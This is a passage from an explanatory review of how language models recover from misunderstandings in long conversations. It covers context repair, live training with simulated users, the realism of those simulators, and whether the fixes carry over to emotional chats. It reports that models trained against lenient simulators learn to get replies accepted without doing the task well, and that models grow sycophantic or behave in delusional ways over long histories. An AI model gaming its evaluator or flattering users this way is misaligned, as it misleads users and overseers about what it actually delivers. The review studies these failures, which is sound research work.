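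Suppose the assistant has recorded the requirements "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $300", and the user has rejected the only flight that meets all three. Of the four flights left, two are cheap, direct evening flights, which break only the first requirement. One is an expensive, direct afternoon flight, which breaks only the third. The last is a cheap evening flight with a stop, which breaks the first two. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 1, each of the first three flights has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the last has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

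Evening flights account for 0.171 of the 0.252 total, so the departure time has a 68% chance of being wrong, compared with 32% for the price and 4% for "direct". Loci keeps every requirement if the highest of these probabilities is low, deletes the suspect requirement if it is high, and asks the user if it is in between. Here it would probably ask about the departure time.

Morosini and colleagues tested this mainly in a game of 20 Questions, in which the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of. In one version they planted misreadings, and in another a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, misread things without prompting. They also tested travel requests with planted errors. The table shows how many more exchanges it took, on average, to reach the right answer after a failure.

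| Repair | Game, planted errors | Game, natural errors | Travel requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Always delete the suspect | 30.2 | 11.1 | under 2.6 |
| Keep, ask or delete | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Starting again did a lot of harm in the game because the assistant lost everything it had learned and could misread the user again. For travel requests, it was only slightly worse than Loci because a few questions recovered the lost details, and deleting the suspect material without asking did the least harm. The harm from deletion therefore depends on how hard the lost information is to recover.

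Asking the model to find its own misreadings worked less well than Loci. In the game with natural errors, Loci needed 41% fewer exchanges than when the model itself chose which answers to check.

The method needs a finite list of things the user might want, a user whose wishes don't change, and a clear rejection. It checks for misunderstandings of what the user wants, not factual errors. It wouldn't detect the false rule for (a+b)², because the tutor understood the question and the student accepted the answer.

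### Practising in live conversations

Repairs to the context have to be repeated in every conversation, whereas training could make the model better at recovering from errors. Training on fixed logs isn't enough. The bound for policy-induced shift suggests that this is because the model isn't trained on the situations its own mistakes create.

Earlier training methods took into account how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. REFUEL, from 2024, has a model generate its own conversations, continues them from different replies to estimate how much better one turns out than another, and uses that estimate to adjust the model. CollabLLM, from 2025, rewards replies for their effect on later turns and encourages the model to ask questions.

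The method of Wang and colleagues combines live practice with a trained user simulator:

1. Qwen3-235B, a large model, plays the user in conversations with Gemma 3 4B, the 4-billion-parameter model to be trained. This produces 1,860 conversations about maths and 16,028 about editing a document.
2. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to reproduce the user's messages, given the task, the correct answer and the conversation so far. It then plays the user and doesn't change any further.
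3. Gemma has 32 separate conversations with this simulator about each task, with up to seven turns each.
4. Only the result at the end counts. In maths, the score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In editing, it is the overlap between the final document and a reference version.
5. Training makes Gemma's replies more likely if the conversation scored above the average for its group of 32, and less likely if it scored below.

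The size of the adjustment depends on how unusual the result is. If 8 of 32 maths conversations succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then counts as (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure as about −0.6. A reply that corrects an earlier mistake gets credit when the conversation succeeds, so this method doesn't need an expert to write the correction, whereas DAgger does. But if all 32 conversations succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them.

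Wang and colleagues compared this with fixed logs and with "naive" live practice, where the simulator has only written instructions. They tested each version three times on 200 maths problems and 200 documents. The table gives the average ± standard deviation across the three runs.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed logs | 85.0% ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
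| Live, naive simulator | 89.3% ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Live, calibrated simulator | 91.5% ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

In maths, live practice with the calibrated simulator beat training on fixed logs by 6.5 points. It beat practice with the naive simulator by only 2.2 points, and in editing it beat fixed logs by only 0.8. Both of these smaller leads could easily be due to chance. A more convincing result is that the model's editing score was 33.8 without training but 26.1 after practice with the naive simulator. It also wrote more after that practice. Wang and colleagues argue that naive simulators accept poor replies, so a model can learn to get its replies accepted without doing the task well.

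The paper describes the calibrated simulator as matching human behaviour, but the simulator's training conversations came from Qwen3-235B. That model also played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers. The version of Gemma trained with the calibrated simulator had therefore trained with an imitation of the test user, while the version trained with the naive simulator had not. The result supports the theory of simulator-induced shift, since training with users like those in the test helped, but it doesn't show that either version would do better with people.

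The maths score is also a poor measure of teaching because it depends on whether the tutor reaches the right answer, not on whether the student could solve the next problem. Training at this scale takes fairly little compute, at four to eight hours per task on 32 high-end processors.

### Using the one-shot answer as a guide

Chen and colleagues, who attributed most failures to the model's earlier replies, train a model to write a better last reply in conversations where it does worse than when it receives the same information in one message. They reward it for a correct answer and give a smaller reward for a reply that the original model would have been likely to write after receiving that single message.

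The smaller reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. The original model calculates these probabilities without seeing the earlier replies, so a reply that copies an old mistake should score poorly.

For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy in multi-turn maths from 77.2% to 90.3%, while rewarding only correct answers raised it to 83.9%. Its accuracy in code rose from 37.0% to 55.2%, even though the training used only maths. The three other models improved by only four to seven percentage points in code. After training, the models still built on their previous reply when it was sound but followed it less closely when it was misleading, which is more useful than ignoring all earlier replies.

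In a test with a simulated user who chose what to reveal next, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths accuracy from 44.3% to 65.4%. The model also wrote 17% more text, and its one-shot accuracy fell by about three points. CollabLLM brought no gain in that test or in Wang and colleagues' maths test, though they had trained it on fixed logs.

Chen and colleagues' method can't correct errors the model would also make in the one-shot setting. It also relies on users eventually supplying everything the model needs, so the model doesn't learn when to ask a question.

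### How realistic are simulated users?

Live practice depends on the simulator, and simulators still differ greatly from people. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be brief and examples of real messages didn't solve the problem. A program shown one real and one simulated session could still identify the real one at least 85% of the time.

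*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulators gave too much information at the start and cooperated too readily. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. A model trained with such simulators gets little practice responding to the complaints that could help it recover.

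The results also raise doubts about Wang and colleagues' simulator. Qwen3-235B, the model it imitated, scored 71.1, hardly better than Qwen2.5-7B, which served as the naive simulator and scored 69.5. The ranking could differ in tutoring or editing, but imitating the larger model doesn't seem to be a reliable way to get realistic behaviour.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real people in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. They had a model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On their main measure, where 0 means identical behaviour, the simulators' best scores were 0.25 in coding and 0.41 in writing. Two sets of real users differed by only 0.03 and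 0.02. Larger models weren't always more realistic, but combining simulators with different habits brought the overall mix of behaviour closer to that of real users.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests whether a simulator's realism matters. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two versions side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with an instructed simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages in 58.1%.

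In a separate automated test, the advantage of the more realistic simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not significant in maths or coding. When the realistic simulator played the user, the gap between the two assistants grew as conversations got longer. In theory, the gap should grow if unrealistic practice leaves a model unprepared for later turns.

Training a simulator on real messages doesn't make it realistic on every task. UserLM-8B, which was trained on real chats, came closest to people in Mehri and colleagues' writing test, though some of its training data overlapped with the test. But it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' customer tasks.

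*SimulatorArena* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that simulators with varied user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in testing. Both views may be right, because a simulator can be good enough to rank finished assistants and still be bad for training them. Training rewards a model for any reply that satisfies the simulator, so the model can learn a bad habit from a small flaw in the simulator.

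### Breaks, memory and outside checks

There is much less evidence for changes to products and habits. None of the companionship trials randomly assigned people to take breaks or carry on. A break also leaves the chat unchanged, so someone who returns to it faces the same replies. Talking to a friend or looking something up during the break may help, but people who feel they have already discussed a problem enough may do neither.

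Limiting memory could stop an error from reaching the next conversation, but it could also remove useful information. Stored profiles made some models less critical of users, while OpenAI's notes about earlier warning signs made replies safer. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats made no difference to people's health, but it didn't test deleting years of stored conversations.

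Outside checks are most promising where a reliable answer exists. A tutoring product could check algebra with a calculator, or ask a second model about a formula without showing it the lesson, so that the tutor's earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it.

False alarms would limit the value of such a check. Suppose a tutor errs in 2% of turns, and the checker catches 80% of the errors but also flags 3% of correct replies. In a 40-turn lesson, the checker would on average catch 0.64 errors and raise about 1.2 false alarms. The student would see nearly twice as many false alarms as correct warnings, and might start to ignore them all.

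Human supervision worked well in the British tutoring trial, where experts checked each message before sending it. But this requires an expert to review every reply, and few people would want a stranger to approve their private conversations. Alerting a person only when software detects a problem could take less staff time, but no one would be alerted to problems the software missed.

### Do the gains carry over to emotional conversations?

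Most of these remedies depend on a known answer or a user with a fixed goal. An emotional conversation may have neither. Someone who feels abandoned by a friend may not know what they want from a chatbot, and an answer they like may not help them.

Rewriting such a conversation as one clear request could make matters worse. If a user believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission, an accurate mediator would state the belief more clearly and remove any doubts the assistant had raised. Loci wouldn't act, because the user has no reason to reject a flattering reply. A fresh start without a summary might do more good, since in tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 behaved in delusional ways more often when it had a longer history. But the user could explain the mission again.

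The rewards used in training have a similar problem. In the automated test by Suh and colleagues, realistic practice helped most on open-ended tasks, but language models scored those replies against checklists. Their study with people covered only writing tasks and measured which reply people preferred. In emotional conversations, people may prefer agreement, so a model trained to give the replies they prefer might become more sycophantic, even if it practised with perfectly realistic users. Kirk and colleagues' participants initially found warmer chatbots more engaging, but were no healthier after a month.

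Some gains probably carry over to conversations with distressed users. If a distressed user asks about the safe dose of a medicine, an outside check works as well as it does in an algebra lesson. OpenAI's results also show that training can change how models respond to self-harm in long conversations, although the next model lost part of the improvement. To find out whether users benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the old or new model and ask how they were doing weeks later.
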